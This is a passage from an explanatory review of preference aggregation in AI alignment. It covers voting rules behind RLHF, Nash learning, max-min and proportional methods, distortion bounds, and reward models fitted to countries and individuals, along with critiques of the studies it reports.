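| Only unanimous ratings | −0.039 |

In one study, keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority voting did. The researchers conclude that disagreement contains useful information about safety and that majority voting suppresses minority views.

A simpler explanation may be that the two successful methods use every rating. Averaging also hides disagreement, since ratings of 1, 3 and 5 have the same average as three ratings of 3, yet it worked almost as well as keeping every individual rating. With three raters and five options, there is often no majority, and the researchers broke ties at random. In those cases, majority voting amounts to using one person's rating, which would explain why majority voting and using a single rating gave similar results. Unanimous ratings probably did worst mainly because they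 left only about 260 responses to learn from.

The study also compared rating scales. Five-point ratings reduced toxicity by 0.242, three-point ratings by 0.225 and binary ones by 0.198, so the five-point scale was about 22% more effective than the binary one. The researchers made the coarser scales by merging categories in the original ratings, and they dropped neutral ratings from the binary version. The comparison therefore measures the effect of discarding detail after collection, and people who see only two options might answer differently.

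The paper argues from these results that inclusive methods make models safer. The experiment provides some evidence that using everyone's ratings needn't make a model more toxic, at least for small models with little or no safety training. It provides much less evidence about inclusion, because every method produced a single chat model that behaves the same way for everyone. Any disagreement preserved in the training data was no longer visible in the result. Lower average toxicity also doesn't show whether the people whom majority voting had overruled were happier with the answers.

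This is harder to assess because GPT-4o-mini was the judge. Two experts checked 50 of its verdicts and agreed with about 85% of them, but people differ over the qualities it was scoring. Models trained on white raters' feedback scored 0.046 higher for emotional awareness than models trained on Black raters' feedback. Their answers may have shown more sensitivity to users' feelings, or GPT-4o-mini may score emotional awareness more as the white raters would. To find out, Black and white raters would need to judge the trained models' answers themselves.

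## How can conflicting preferences be combined into one model's behaviour?

A developer who has recorded raters' disagreements still has to decide how the chat model will behave. Many users have no rating history, and some services may need to give everyone the same answer. In these cases, the developer needs a rule for combining conflicting preferences into a shared default.

Ordinary reward model training already combines conflicting preferences with a voting rule, because its scores follow Borda count. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* describes this rule as a "hidden ballot" in the training formula. Researchers have proposed several explicit rules to replace it, and these differ mainly in how they treat minorities.

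### Maximising average utility

One rule is to choose the response with the highest average utility, where utility is a number for how much a person values a response. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) defends this rule with a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. The theorem assumes that each person's preferences between gambles, and society's, satisfy the standard axioms of rational choice. It also assumes that society treats people alike and is indifferent between two gambles whenever every member is. Under these assumptions, society must rank options by the sum of people's utilities.

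The usual objection is that a sum can justify a large loss for a few people if many others gain a little. Averaging also has a practical problem, which is that comparisons don't show utilities directly. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the resulting loss by a method's distortion:

distortion = best achievable average utility / average utility the method delivers

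Distortion is the ratio of the best possible average utility to the average utility a method achieves, in the population where the method does worst. A distortion of 2 means the method guarantees only half of the best average utility.

Gölz and colleagues put everyone's utilities on a scale from 0 to 1 and assume that each person follows their own Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(u(A) − u(B))))

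Here β measures how reliably people choose the response they value more. It is unrelated to the β that limits how far training can move a policy. If β is 5, a person picks the response they value more 73% of the time when the two utilities differ by 0.2, and 99% of the time when they differ by 1.

If each rater makes one comparison and there are many possible responses, no method can guarantee a distortion below

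(β / 2) × (1 + exp(−β)) / (1 − exp(−β))

which is close to β/2 for large β. For β = 5 it equals 2.5 × 1.0067 / 0.9933, or about 2.53. Even with unlimited raters, a method can therefore guarantee at most about 39% of the best average utility.

The loss occurs because choices reveal less about a preference as it gets stronger. With β at 5, a utility gap of 0.2 raises the chance of picking the better response from 50% to 73%, but widening the gap by another 0.8 raises it only to 99%. Mild preferences therefore have more influence per unit of utility than strong ones.

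Suppose 20% of people value response A at 1 and all other responses at 0, while the other 80% value A at 0 and all other responses at 0.1. When A is compared with another response, almost everyone in the small group picks A, but 62% of the large group picks the other response, so the vote splits almost exactly 50–50. Every other pair also splits 50–50, since nobody has a preference between the other responses. A therefore can't be distinguished from the others by the votes, even though its average utility is 0.20 and theirs is 0.08. A method that relies on these votes has to guess, and if there are many responses, it will usually choose one with an average utility of 0.08.

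Collecting several comparisons from each rater could help, because a method might then detect that some people pick A consistently and choose at random otherwise. This is another reason to keep raters' identities. Ordinary RLHF wouldn't benefit. Gölz and colleagues prove that the same lower bound applies to it however many comparisons each rater makes.

If people always choose the response they value more, the guarantees also get worse as the number of possible responses grows. This matters for chat models because they can word an answer in countless ways. *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (2025) avoids this problem by assuming that utility is a weighted sum of a response's features. Its guarantees depend on the number of features, so adding duplicate responses doesn't weaken them.

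### How much worse ordinary training can be

With no limit on how far the policy can move, the distortion of ordinary RLHF is at most the square of the lower bound, which is about 6.4 for β = 5. For large β, this distortion is at least roughly β, twice the lower bound.

RLHF normally limits how far the policy can move, and under that limit its distortion can grow exponentially with β. Gölz and colleagues prove this with three responses. Nearly everyone values C at 1, A at 1/β and B at 0, while a tiny minority values B at 1 and the others at 0. Almost all the comparisons involve C, so the scores of A and B depend on how often each beats C. Both usually lose, but B can win slightly more often because the minority almost always picks it.

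If the starting policy almost never produces C, and the limit on its movement prevents training from changing that, training favours B over A. For β = 5, a minority of 2.3% is enough to cause this, even though A's average utility is more than eight times B's. For β = 10, 0.016% is enough, and the ratio exceeds 600. The distortion can be unlimited if the method for choosing pairs makes some responses appear together more often than they would by chance.

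The exponential result holds only when raters judge responses very different from those the policy normally produces. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, cite a proof by Oko and colleagues that the distortion of RLHF grows only in proportion to β if both responses in every comparison come from the starting policy and the developer caps extreme reward scores. The exponential result is therefore best read as a warning about mismatched data, which can arise when a developer trains a new model on an old public dataset.

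### Nash learning as a game between two policies

Nash learning from human feedback achieves the lowest distortion that Gölz and colleagues' bound allows. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) replaces the reward model with a preference model, which estimates the share of people who prefer one response to another. It then sets up a game in which two players each choose a policy, and a player's payoff is the chance that a random person prefers their policy's response to the other's. The solution, a Nash equilibrium, is a policy that no other policy can beat more than half the time.

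If one response wins a majority against every other, the solution is to give that response every time. Otherwise it is a mixture. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, give an example with three people and three colours:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Red | Blue | Green |
| Bob | Green | Red | Blue |
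| Carla | Blue | Green | Red |

Suppose three people compare red, blue and green. Two prefer red to blue, two prefer blue to green, and two prefer green to red. If a policy always names the same colour, another colour beats it by two votes to one. A policy that names each colour a third of the time can't lose on average to any other policy. An ordinary reward model should score the colours equally, but small random variations in training would probably put one slightly ahead, and the policy could end up naming only that one.

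In practice, the policy trains against a blend of its current and starting versions. The policy and the blend each produce a response, and the reward is the preference model's estimate of how likely the policy's response is to be preferred.

The solution performs well on average utility because it wins at least half of its comparisons with any other policy, including the one with the highest average utility. For β = 5, Gölz and colleagues' proof implies that a policy with less than 39% of that highest utility would lose more than half of its comparisons with the best policy, so the solution must achieve at least 39%. This guarantee holds regardless of how the developer chooses pairs to compare or limits how far the policy can move.

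But the guarantee depends on people choosing less consistently when they care less. In the earlier example of students applying to college, if everyone always picks the answer they value more, Nash learning gives essay tips every time, even though grant information has the higher average value.

Munos and colleagues argue that their solution suits diverse populations because the mixture changes gradually as the population changes. This is true of cycles like the one with colours. With only two responses, however, Nash learning follows the majority. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* that both Nash learning and RLHF without a limit on the policy's movement give the same response every time if it has even a tiny lead. If support for response A rises from 49% to 51%, its share of the answers jumps from zero to 100%.

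### Putting the worst-off group first

Another rule is to make the least satisfied group as satisfied as possible. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, do this in four steps:

1. Choose the number of groups, and start with one reward model for each.
2. Assign each rater to the reward model that best predicts their comparisons.
3. Retrain each reward model on the comparisons of its assigned raters. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the groups settle.
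4. Find the group whose reward model gives the current policy the lowest average reward, and update the policy to raise that reward. Repeat, checking each time which group is lowest.

Suppose a developer has to choose between two policies for a population with a large group and a small one:

| | Reward for the 80% group | Reward for the 20% group | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy X | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.76 | 0.2 |
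| Policy Y | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.6 |

Averaging picks X, and max-min picks Y. The argument for Y is that it serves nobody badly, and that a group shouldn't get poor answers just because it is small. But max-min ignores group size. It would still pick Y if the small group were 1% of the population, or if Y gave the large group a reward of only 0.21.

The result also depends on how the developer divides the population into groups. Suppose the large group contains a minority, 20% of the whole population, who get 0.9 from X but only 0.1 from Y. The rest of the large group, 60% of the population, get 0.9 from X and about 0.77 from Y, so the large group's averages are the same as before. If the developer uses three groups instead of two, the lowest reward is 0.2 under X and 0.1 under Y, and max-min switches to X. In MaxMin-RLHF, the developer picks the number of groups in advance, and this choice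 can change which group's low reward determines the result.

Chakraborty and colleagues tested the method on simulated preferences. In a small experiment with GPT-2, an early language model, 80% of the training preferences favoured positive film reviews and 20% favoured short ones. Ordinary RLHF produced positive but long reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short. This conflict is easy to resolve because one review can satisfy both groups, which would be impossible if they disagreed about whether a reply to a grieving user should be religious or secular.

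In a larger experiment, GPT-4 simulated 60 raters, split evenly between two groups with different tastes. The method assigned every rater to the correct group within four rounds. The researchers also trained single reward models on unequal mixtures of the two groups' preferences. When one group outnumbered the other ten to one, the reward model predicted 72% of the larger group's choices but only 42% of the smaller group's, which is worse than guessing.

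GPT-4 then compared the trained chat models' answers with those of the original model. For one pair of groups, the win rates were:

| Training method | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.5% | 60.0% |
| Single reward model, equal groups | 56.0% | 52.0% |
| Single reward model, first group ten times larger | 55.1% | 45.1% |

MaxMin-RLHF did best for both groups, but the test had only 50 prompts, so each win rate has a standard error of about seven points. In the fairest comparison, with the single reward model trained on equal groups, its advantage for the second group is about eight points. *MPO* (2025) also objects that balancing competing objectives makes training unstable and that training several reward models takes a lot of compute.

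### Giving each view its share of the answers

Under a proportional rule, the model gives each response in proportion to the number of people who rank it first. The simplest version, called "random dictatorship", picks a person at random and gives their favourite response. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) uses it as the main example of a rule that gives people no reason to lie about their preferences. Anyone who names a false favourite only lowers their chance of getting the real one.

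Comparisons don't show what share of people like each response best, so a developer can't apply this rule exactly to ordinary preference data. Kim and colleagues use an upper limit on that share instead. If only 45% of people prefer B to A, at most 45% can have B as their favourite. Each response's limit is therefore the lowest share of people who prefer it to any one rival, and the policy gives each response with a probability proportional to its limit.

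In an earlier example, 55% of raters ranked three responses A, B, C and the other 45% ranked them B, C, A. The worst results are 55% for A, 45% for B and 0% for C. The rules then produce very different policies:

| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borda count (ordinary RLHF without a limit on movement) | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Nash learning | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Kim and colleagues' rule | 55% | 45% | 0% |

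Here the proportional method matches people's favourites perfectly, but it is less accurate when the comparisons are ambiguous. In the earlier case where raters split 50–50 on every pair, all three responses have a limit of 50%, so each gets a third of the answers, even if nobody likes B best.

The method also limits what a group can gain by misreporting its preferences. A group with share w of the population can't raise its favourite above (1 + w) / 2 of the answers, which is 60% for a group that makes up 20% of the population. The limit is loose, but neither Borda count nor Nash learning has a comparable one.

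Kim and colleagues tested the rules on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. People preferred the films recommended by ordinary RLHF to a random film 78% of the time, and Nash learning did about as well. The proportional method scored 60%, but it gave every film at least 49% of its fair share of recommendations, defined as the proportion of people who ranked the film first. The other two methods never recommended some people's favourite films.

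The results for language models were less clear. In a test about favourite colours, a small Qwen model trained proportionally gave at least one colour only 9% of its fair share. On ordinary prompts, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, the method was more proportional than DPO for differences in style (50% against 38%) but only slightly more for differences in expertise (14% against 13%).

A proportional policy, which gives each answer as often as users prefer it, has a lower win rate than a policy that always gives the most popular answer. Suppose 80% of users prefer one answer and 20% prefer another. Always giving the popular answer satisfies 80% of requests. The proportional policy satisfies 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%, because it chooses answers without information about who is asking. The minority gets its preferred answer a fifth of the time instead of never. That is an improvement, but a student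 in the minority who needs to hear about grants would still get the other answer 80% of the time.

### Letting a jury of reward models vote

A developer can also wait until the model answers to combine preferences. Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, fits a separate reward model to each rater, using low-rank reward models to reduce the resources needed, and selects some of them as a jury. The chat model writes several candidate responses, each reward model in the jury ranks them, and a voting rule picks the winner. The developer can inspect every ranking, which is impossible when training has merged everyone's preferences into one score.

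The jury can change as values change. Freedman's method periodically asks new people a small set of questions, fits reward models to their answers, and removes the jurors that have served longest. Keeping jurors for longer makes the jury a larger and better sample, but also more out of date. If a population's values move by at most δ per period, a jury recruited over the last five periods lags behind the population's current values by at most 2δ on average.

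Freedman tried the method on simulated people from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries, with hand-specified moral priorities. With 20 comparisons per person, the fitted reward models ordered 86–91% of response pairs correctly. Juries of 30 then voted on questions about gender equality, marriage and witchcraft, under four voting rules. The four rules produced the same most frequent winner in seven of nine cases when all the jurors came from one century, but in only one of three when the jury mixed all three centuries.

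The experiment is too artificial to show how real juries would vote, but the pattern makes sense. The voting rule matters little when jurors mostly agree, so it matters most for the contested questions that a jury is meant to settle. Freedman prefers instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the response with the fewest first choices, because adding near-copies of a response doesn't change the result.

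Jurors can represent written principles instead of people. Hollender and Kraiczy treat principles such as helpfulness and harmlessness as voters. This approach would also suit a collective constitution, in which members of the public write the principles. Whether the jurors represent people or principles, someone still has to choose them and the responses they evaluate.

### Guarantees for every group at once

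A result that is good for the population as a whole can still be bad for some groups. Brodkey and colleagues address this with a method for services that know something about their users, such as their age or saved settings. The developer lists the groups in advance, and users in different groups can get different mixtures of responses. As the number of comparisons grows, the method gives every listed group the same distortion guarantee that Nash learning gives the whole population, measured against the best single mixture for that group.

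A developer could run Nash learning on each group separately if the groups didn't overlap. But a woman over 55 belongs to at least two groups, and the model can give her only one answer. Training a policy for every combination of ten overlapping groups could require 1,024 policies, most with very little data.

Brodkey and colleagues instead keep a separate mixture of responses for each group and give each user a weighted average of their groups' mixtures. Each new comparison updates the mixture of every group the rater belongs to. The number of comparisons needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, although small groups still need many raters.

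They tested the method on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, with six overlapping groups defined by traits such as age and coffee expertise. The program saw one simulated comparison per person, and the ratings then showed how satisfied each group would be. Average distortion for the worst-served group was:

| Method | Worst-group distortion | Share of that group's best average utility |
|---|---|---|
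| Groupwise method | 1.08 | 93% |
| Random coffee | 1.12 | 89% |
| Nash learning | 1.28 | 78% |

Nash learning raised average satisfaction across the population, but its worst-served group was less satisfied than it would have been with a random coffee. In a second test, which used artificial ratings of six answers to "Why is the sky blue?", the groupwise method scored 1.07 and Nash learning scored 1.36.

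These tests used a few fixed options and didn't train a chat model. The researchers also chose the coffee groups by judgement after looking at part of the data, partly to include groups with unusual tastes, so the advantage may be smaller for other groups. The theoretical guarantee also depends on the groups. If a group's members share a favourite response and the policy is free to give it, the guaranteed distortion approaches 1. If group membership is unrelated to preferences, the guarantee is no better than for a single shared policy. Since background often predicts little about a rater's judgements, grouping people by demographics may not help much.

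### Comparing one person's gain with another's

Averaging assumes that a one-point gain means the same for everybody. If policy Y replaces policy X, each member of the large group loses 0.3 points and each member of the small group gains 0.4. X has the higher average, but Y is better overall if a point means more than three times as much to someone in the small group as to someone in the large one.

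Max-min compares groups' reward levels instead of their gains, which is a problem because Bradley–Terry scores have no natural zero. Adding 0.5 to all of the small group's scores would raise its reward to 0.7 under X and 1.1 under Y. The lowest reward would then be 0.7 under X and 0.6 under Y, so max-min would switch to X even though nobody's preferences had changed. Averaging would still pick X, because the shift adds the same amount to both policies' averages.

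Gölz and colleagues make people comparable by putting their utilities on the same 0-to-1 scale and giving them all the same β, which sets how consistently people choose the option they prefer. Under this assumption, someone who picks A over B 73% of the time has a weaker preference than someone who picks it 99% of the time. But the first person might care a great deal and choose carelessly. A utility gap of 0.2 with β = 5 produces the same choice probabilities as a gap of 1 with β = 1, so comparisons can't distinguish a mild preference from a strong one expressed carelessly.

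*Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* discusses another common assumption, that each person's utilities run from 0 for their least favourite response to 1 for their favourite. This gives everyone equal influence, but it removes the differences in need that averaging is supposed to capture. In the college example, rescaling each student's values for the two answers in this way puts essay tips ahead by 0.80 to 0.20, which reverses the ranking by the original averages.

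Nash learning, proportional rules and juries depend only on who prefers what, so a developer can use them without measuring utility. In Freedman's method, for example, multiplying all of a juror's scores by ten doesn't change the juror's ballot. Their drawback, shared with Borda count, is that strong preferences count no more than weak ones.

The groupwise guarantee avoids comparing groups with each other because it measures each group's result as a ratio to that group's own best result. It still averages utilities within each group and needs a meaningful zero, since adding a constant to everyone's utilities would change the ratio.

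Comparisons alone can't show which of these assumptions is right, but a developer can check how much a decision depends on them. In the example of X and Y, the result of averaging changes only if the small group's points are worth more than three times as much as the large group's. The result of max-min changes if the small group's scores rise by more than 0.4. This is a good reason not to use max-min on Bradley–Terry scores until the developer has fixed a common zero, for instance by asking every group to rate the same response as barely acceptable.

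## How can a reward model be fitted to a country or a community?

A shared default settles every conflict the same way for everyone. A developer who knows which country or community a user belongs to can instead give each group its own reward model and combine preferences only within the group. To learn what a group prefers, the developer can use its members' comparisons or survey answers, or name the group in a prompt and rely on what a language model already associates with it. Comparisons are the most direct evidence, but hardly any exist for most countries.

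### Training on the group's own comparisons

The simplest method is to continue training a general reward model on one group's comparisons, but few groups have enough of them. Even PRISM, a broad dataset, has only nine raters from India, nine from Japan and one from Brazil.

*Group Preference Optimization* (Zhao, Dang and Grover, 2023) is an early method for working with so little data. It trains a small add-on module across many groups. At each step, the module takes some of one group's scored answers and predicts that group's scores for other answers. After training on enough groups, it can predict a new group's preferences from a handful of examples, with no further training. On multiple-choice opinion survey questions, it beat the strongest competing method by an average of 7.1% for 22 US demographic groups and 8.4% for people in 14 countries. However, the module was predicting how popular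 each option was, which is easier than judging a chat response.

Oh, Deepak and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models*, work with ratings of chat responses. Their method (SCPO) uses a general reward model to find the comparisons that set a country's raters apart. It first scores both responses in each pair and keeps the pair only if

P(chosen over rejected), according to the general reward model < τ

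With τ at 0.5, this keeps the pairs on which the general reward model would have picked the other response. The remaining pairs, in their view, mostly teach what the model already knows. Each pair that survives then gets a weight:

weight = min(1, exp((general score of chosen − general score of rejected) / β))

Here β controls how quickly the weight falls as the disagreement grows. Training minimises the usual −log P(chosen over rejected), multiplied by this weight.

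Filtering selects pairs on which the rater and the general reward model disagree, but weighting then reduces the influence of the strongest disagreements, because Oh and colleagues think these are more likely to be mistakes or extreme opinions. A South African rater chose one poem about family over another that the general reward model scored only 0.28 points higher, so with β at 1 the pair has a weight of 0.76. A Canadian rater asked whether they were too old to learn Japanese, and preferred an ordinary helpful answer to one that began "I am 58 and have always wanted to learn a new language". The general reward model scored the rejected answer 6.25 points higher, so the pair's weight is 0.002.

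The Canadian rater was surely right. The general reward model had overrated a bad answer, so the disagreement has nothing to do with Canada. But the weight would be just as low if a country's raters firmly held a view that the general reward model had never learned, so the method can suppress the differences it was designed to find.

Oh and colleagues tested SCPO on seven countries that each had more than 20 raters in PRISM: Australia, Canada, Chile, Israel, Mexico, New Zealand and South Africa. They started from a small reward model by the open-source project OpenAssistant. The table shows how often each version predicted the choices of raters left out of training, averaged over the countries. The last column covers only pairs on which the general reward model disagreed with the rater, so that model scores zero there by definition.

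| Training on the country's comparisons | All pairs | Pairs where raters differ from the general reward model |
|---|---|---|
| None (general reward model) | 58.6% | 0% |
| All comparisons, equally weighted | 62.1% | 27.4% |
| Filtering only | 46.9% | 63.0% |
| Weighting only | 61.1% | 18.2% |
| SCPO, initial settings | 62.7% | 40.6% |
| SCPO, tuned settings | 63.4% | 28.7% |

A reward model trained only on disagreements learns to disagree, and its overall accuracy falls below chance. Adding the weights fixes this. The tuned version, with τ at 0.7, predicts the most choices overall, but on the distinctive pairs it is barely better than ordinary training. For a developer who wants the model to reflect a country's differences, the initial settings seem better, because they lose less than one point of overall accuracy and gain 12 points on the distinctive pairs.

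The method saves data because its filter keeps only about 40–60% of the comparisons. Filtering also works better than choosing the same number of pairs at random, which gave 60.3%.

The overall gain over ordinary training is only 1.3 points, and it may be overstated because the paper mentions no separate data for tuning and the chosen values of τ and β are the ones that did best on the test comparisons. A country with 25 raters would also have only about four in the test set. When Oh and colleagues started from Tülu 3, a larger and more recent reward model, the best version of their method scored 63.0%, compared with 62.9% for ordinary training.

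They also report that their method matches national survey answers much better than Group Preference Optimization, scoring 89.7 to 83.3 on a 100-point similarity scale. They averaged these scores over four countries, leaving out New Zealand and Israel because ordinary training had beaten their method there. In Australia, one of the four, Group Preference Optimization did slightly better.

### Turning survey answers into comparisons

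Surveys cover countries that chatbot studies don't. *PLURAL* draws on the Integrated Values Survey, in which 156,658 people in 92 countries answered questions about family, work, religion and politics, mostly face to face. The researchers selected 100 of these people from each of 20 countries, matching each sample to the national population on sex, age and education. They kept 41 groups of questions about how people ought to live and dropped those about facts or personal habits.

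A language model then received one person's demographic details and their answers to one group of questions. It invented five situations in which such a person might ask a chatbot for advice, each with a reply that fitted the person's answers and one that went against them. A second prompt expanded the replies to a natural length. This makes 20,500 synthetic comparisons per country. (The paper puts the total at about 500,000, though 20 countries at that rate would give 410,000.)

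To see whether a model could learn from this data, the researchers used direct preference optimisation to fine-tune a small Llama model separately for India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe. They compared each model with GLOBE, an older study of managers that scores societies on nine dimensions, such as assertiveness and respect for hierarchy. Each model answered 900 everyday dilemmas, and GPT-5 Mini scored the answers on GLOBE's seven-point scales. Fine-tuning reduced the average distance from the country's GLOBE scores by 15.7% (Japan) to 27.7% (India). Telling the original model which country the user came from reduced the distance by only 1.4–6.3%.

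The survey answers themselves seem to matter. When the researchers repeated the process for India with invented personas in place of real respondents, the error fell by 7.0%, compared with 18.1% for the survey data. Both versions used about 5,000 comparisons. The gains were smaller on other models, at 6–7% for two Qwen models trained on the Brazilian data.

Much of the improvement isn't specific to a country. The five fine-tuned models differed from one another by 0.089 points on average, while the countries' real profiles differ by 0.494, so the models reproduced only 18% of the variation. For India, training cut the error from 1.304 to 0.943. If the Brazilian model differs from the Indian one by the average amount, its error for India is at most 0.943 + 0.089, or 1.03, so training on Brazilians would give Indians at least three-quarters of the improvement. Fine-tuning directly on the preferred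 replies preserved up to 30% of the variation, so the loss is partly due to the training method.

In a blind test, 104 raters in India, Brazil and Japan compared the fine-tuned model's replies with the original's. They preferred the fine-tuned model's replies 72% of the time in India, 71% in Japan and 58% in Brazil, though the Brazilian result could be chance. Another 72 raters chose it over a model trained on Community Alignment 62% of the time in India and 52% in Brazil. The researchers used the 36 dilemmas on which the two models' automatic scores differed most, so people would probably notice less difference in ordinary conversation. Most of the Indian and Brazilian raters were men under 40.

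These raters chose which reply was more typical of values commonly held in their country. They also chose which was closer to their own values, but the paper doesn't report those answers because the sample was too small to represent a country. The test therefore supports the claim that the model can portray a country's values, but it doesn't show whether people there would rather use it.

### What gets lost between a survey and a conversation

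The "preferred" reply in *PLURAL* is a language model's guess, based on a person's survey answers, about what that person would like. Nobody in the survey saw the conversations, and an opinion about how people should live doesn't settle how a chatbot should give advice. In one example, a factory worker asks whether to join an unofficial strike after two accidents in a month, and the preferred reply firmly advises against it. A respondent who disapproves of such strikes in general might still think differently about this one, or might want a chatbot to explain the risks on both sides and leave the decision to them.

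The conversion probably also exaggerates opinions, because the prompt told the generating model to "take sides" and not to sound neutral. A mild survey answer can therefore produce as forceful a pair of replies as a strong one. All the conversations are in English. The generating models filled in local details from their own knowledge and occasionally made mistakes, such as placing a cannabis shop in Japan, where the drug is illegal.

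The synthetic comparisons do seem to preserve the basic direction of people's survey answers. When the researchers checked 50 comparisons by hand, 98% were faithful to the survey. A simple classifier could identify a respondent's country, out of five, 89% of the time from the survey answers and 78% of the time from the synthetic comparisons. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. An awkward result of this faithfulness is that the dataset includes arguments that men have more right to a job than women whenever a respondent thought so.

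In *CRISP* (2026), several language models answer questions about culturally delicate situations, and an automatic evaluator, instead of human respondents, scores the answers for appropriateness. Reward models trained on these scores were better than general ones at picking the best of several answers. This is useful evidence that general reward models miss something learnable about social norms, but the judgements didn't come from members of the culture.

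### Describing the group in the prompt

The easiest option is to tell a model whom it should represent. For example, a developer could prompt a model to predict how a Kenyan user would rate a response, then use that rating as the reward. This works only if the model can accurately predict what Kenyans think and how much they disagree.

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Demographic Pluralism*, try to represent disagreement within a country accurately by dividing its population into groups. For each survey question, a language model chooses the relevant traits, which always include age and gender and sometimes education, religion or ethnicity. The method takes each trait's share of the population from public statistics and multiplies the shares to estimate the size of each combination. If half of a country is female, 20% is over 60 and 30% is Catholic, the estimate for Catholic women over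 60 is 3%, though the true figure is higher if older people are more often Catholic. The method removes implausible combinations. A model then invents a typical member of each remaining group and several viewpoints that people in the group might hold. It predicts answers from each viewpoint, and the method averages the predictions.

The team compared the results with real answers from 131 countries, using a distance that is zero when two sets of percentages match. With one Qwen model, the distance was 0.408 when naming only the country and 0.276 with the new method. Modular Pluralism, an earlier method that combines models trained on text from different communities, gave 0.337. Across four models and two sets of questions, the new method reduced the distance by 8.4–26.4% relative to Modular Pluralism.

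Using several viewpoints per group made a large difference. In a check with another Qwen model, the distance from survey records for particular groups was 0.267 with several viewpoints and 0.381 with one. Counting every group equally worked slightly better than weighting groups by size, which is odd because an accurate national average needs the sizes. Wu and colleagues found that predictions tended to be worse for the larger groups. The method produces percentages for fixed survey options and trains no reward model, so a developer would still have to turn its output into scores for chat responses.

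### Stereotyping and flattening

Simpler prompts have worked less well. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) reports that political views explain about 10% of the variation in real answers to US survey questions about gender roles, but 60–69% of the variation in models' simulated answers. A model told that someone is conservative therefore relies far too much on that label when predicting the person's views on women and work.

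A model can produce such a figure by pushing the groups' averages apart or by making members of each group too similar. Suppose differences between groups contribute 1 unit of variance and differences within groups contribute 9, so group membership explains 10% of the variance. If a model shrinks the variance within groups to 0.5 and leaves the averages unchanged, group membership explains 67%.

Simulated survey respondents can exaggerate or understate the differences between countries, depending on the prompt. In *Cultural Divergence Preservation*, Chae, Choi and colleagues (2026) had four models simulate 300 survey respondents per country. When the prompt gave only the country, the differences between countries were 184–501% as large as in real surveys. When it gave a detailed persona, with beliefs, personality and lifestyle, they were 14–59% as large. These traits came from the same list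 for every country, which may explain why the simulated countries were so alike.

In *Alignment by Stereotyping*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) gave seven models the demographic profiles of 1,000 survey respondents and compared the models' answers with each person's own. The profiles improved the average match for five models. For GPT-5.1, the correlation rose from 0.584 with no information about the person to 0.613 with a profile. But for 81% of people, GPT-5.1's answers were closer to the middle of the person's demographic group than the person's own answers were. If the answers had come from another real member of the group, this would be true for about 50% of people.

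Some of this is unavoidable, because anyone who knows only a stranger's age, education and region does best on average by guessing near the middle of the group.

Zhong and colleagues suggest using conversation history instead of a profile, which reduced GPT-5.1's figure from 81% to 32%. The model's answers moved away from the stereotype, but their correlation with people's real answers also fell, to between 0.54 and 0.57, lower than with no information at all. GPT-5 had written the conversations from the same demographic profiles, so they probably contained little about anyone's actual values.

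The wording of the label also matters. A name, a dialect and an explicit statement can all suggest the same group, but Tonneau (2026) found in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* that different cues change a model's answers in only partly overlapping ways. Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) compared six kinds of cue in *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* and found that the choice of cue can change which group differences a researcher reports. Wu and Bodhwani recommend including questions on which the groups really agree, to check whether the model produces differences that don't exist.

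### Does a country stand for a culture?

All three approaches usually treat a country as the group, mainly because the data is grouped by country. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026) describes a dispute among social scientists about whether this is reasonable. Ronald Fischer and Shalom Schwartz argued in 2011 that values vary much more within countries than between them. Plamen Akaliyski and colleagues replied in 2021 that nations are still powerful cultural units, with a stronger influence than demographic divisions or shared religions.

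Wightman and colleagues measured how closely each person's survey answers matched those of ten chat models, using 50,116 people in 30 countries, nearly all of them European. Country alone explained between 7% and 28% of the variation in how closely people matched a model, depending on the model. This was about as much as, or more than, 15 social characteristics explained together, including education, income and religion. Adjusting the countries to have the same mix of people hardly changed the differences between them, so demographics explain little of those differences.

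But even country and all 15 characteristics together left at least 57% of the variation unexplained. On the 21 questions about basic personal values, country mattered much less for most of the models. Wightman and colleagues suggest that the broader questions reflect a country's political climate and media. If so, a national reward model should be more useful for questions about public institutions than for advice about how to live. The evidence is indirect, because the study measured people's agreement with chatbots rather than their values.

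In Zhang and colleagues' five-country survey, too, people's choices varied widely within each country and much less between countries. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that national averages can hide the views of minorities within a country. PRISM's raters all knew English, so the Chileans and Mexicans among them are an unusual sample. Smaller groups may be more uniform, but each has fewer raters to learn from, and many communities cross national borders.

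One Japanese rater in the *PLURAL* study wrote that Japanese society as a whole emphasises harmony and unity, but that they personally cared more about individual expression and diversity.

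## How can a reward model learn one person's preferences from a few ratings?

A reward model fitted to Japan as a whole would serve that rater badly. A developer needs the rater's own feedback to learn what they want, but an ordinary user might make only ten or twenty comparisons.

Ten comparisons from one person are far too few to train a reward model from scratch. In one common design, a language model turns each response into 4,096 numbers, and the reward model multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. Some set of 4,096 weights will reproduce almost any ten choices, even random ones, so a perfect fit is no evidence that the model can predict the person's eleventh choice.

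Practical methods therefore use a large group's comparisons to learn how preferences tend to vary, and use a new person's few comparisons only to work out where that person falls within that variation.

### Low-rank reward models

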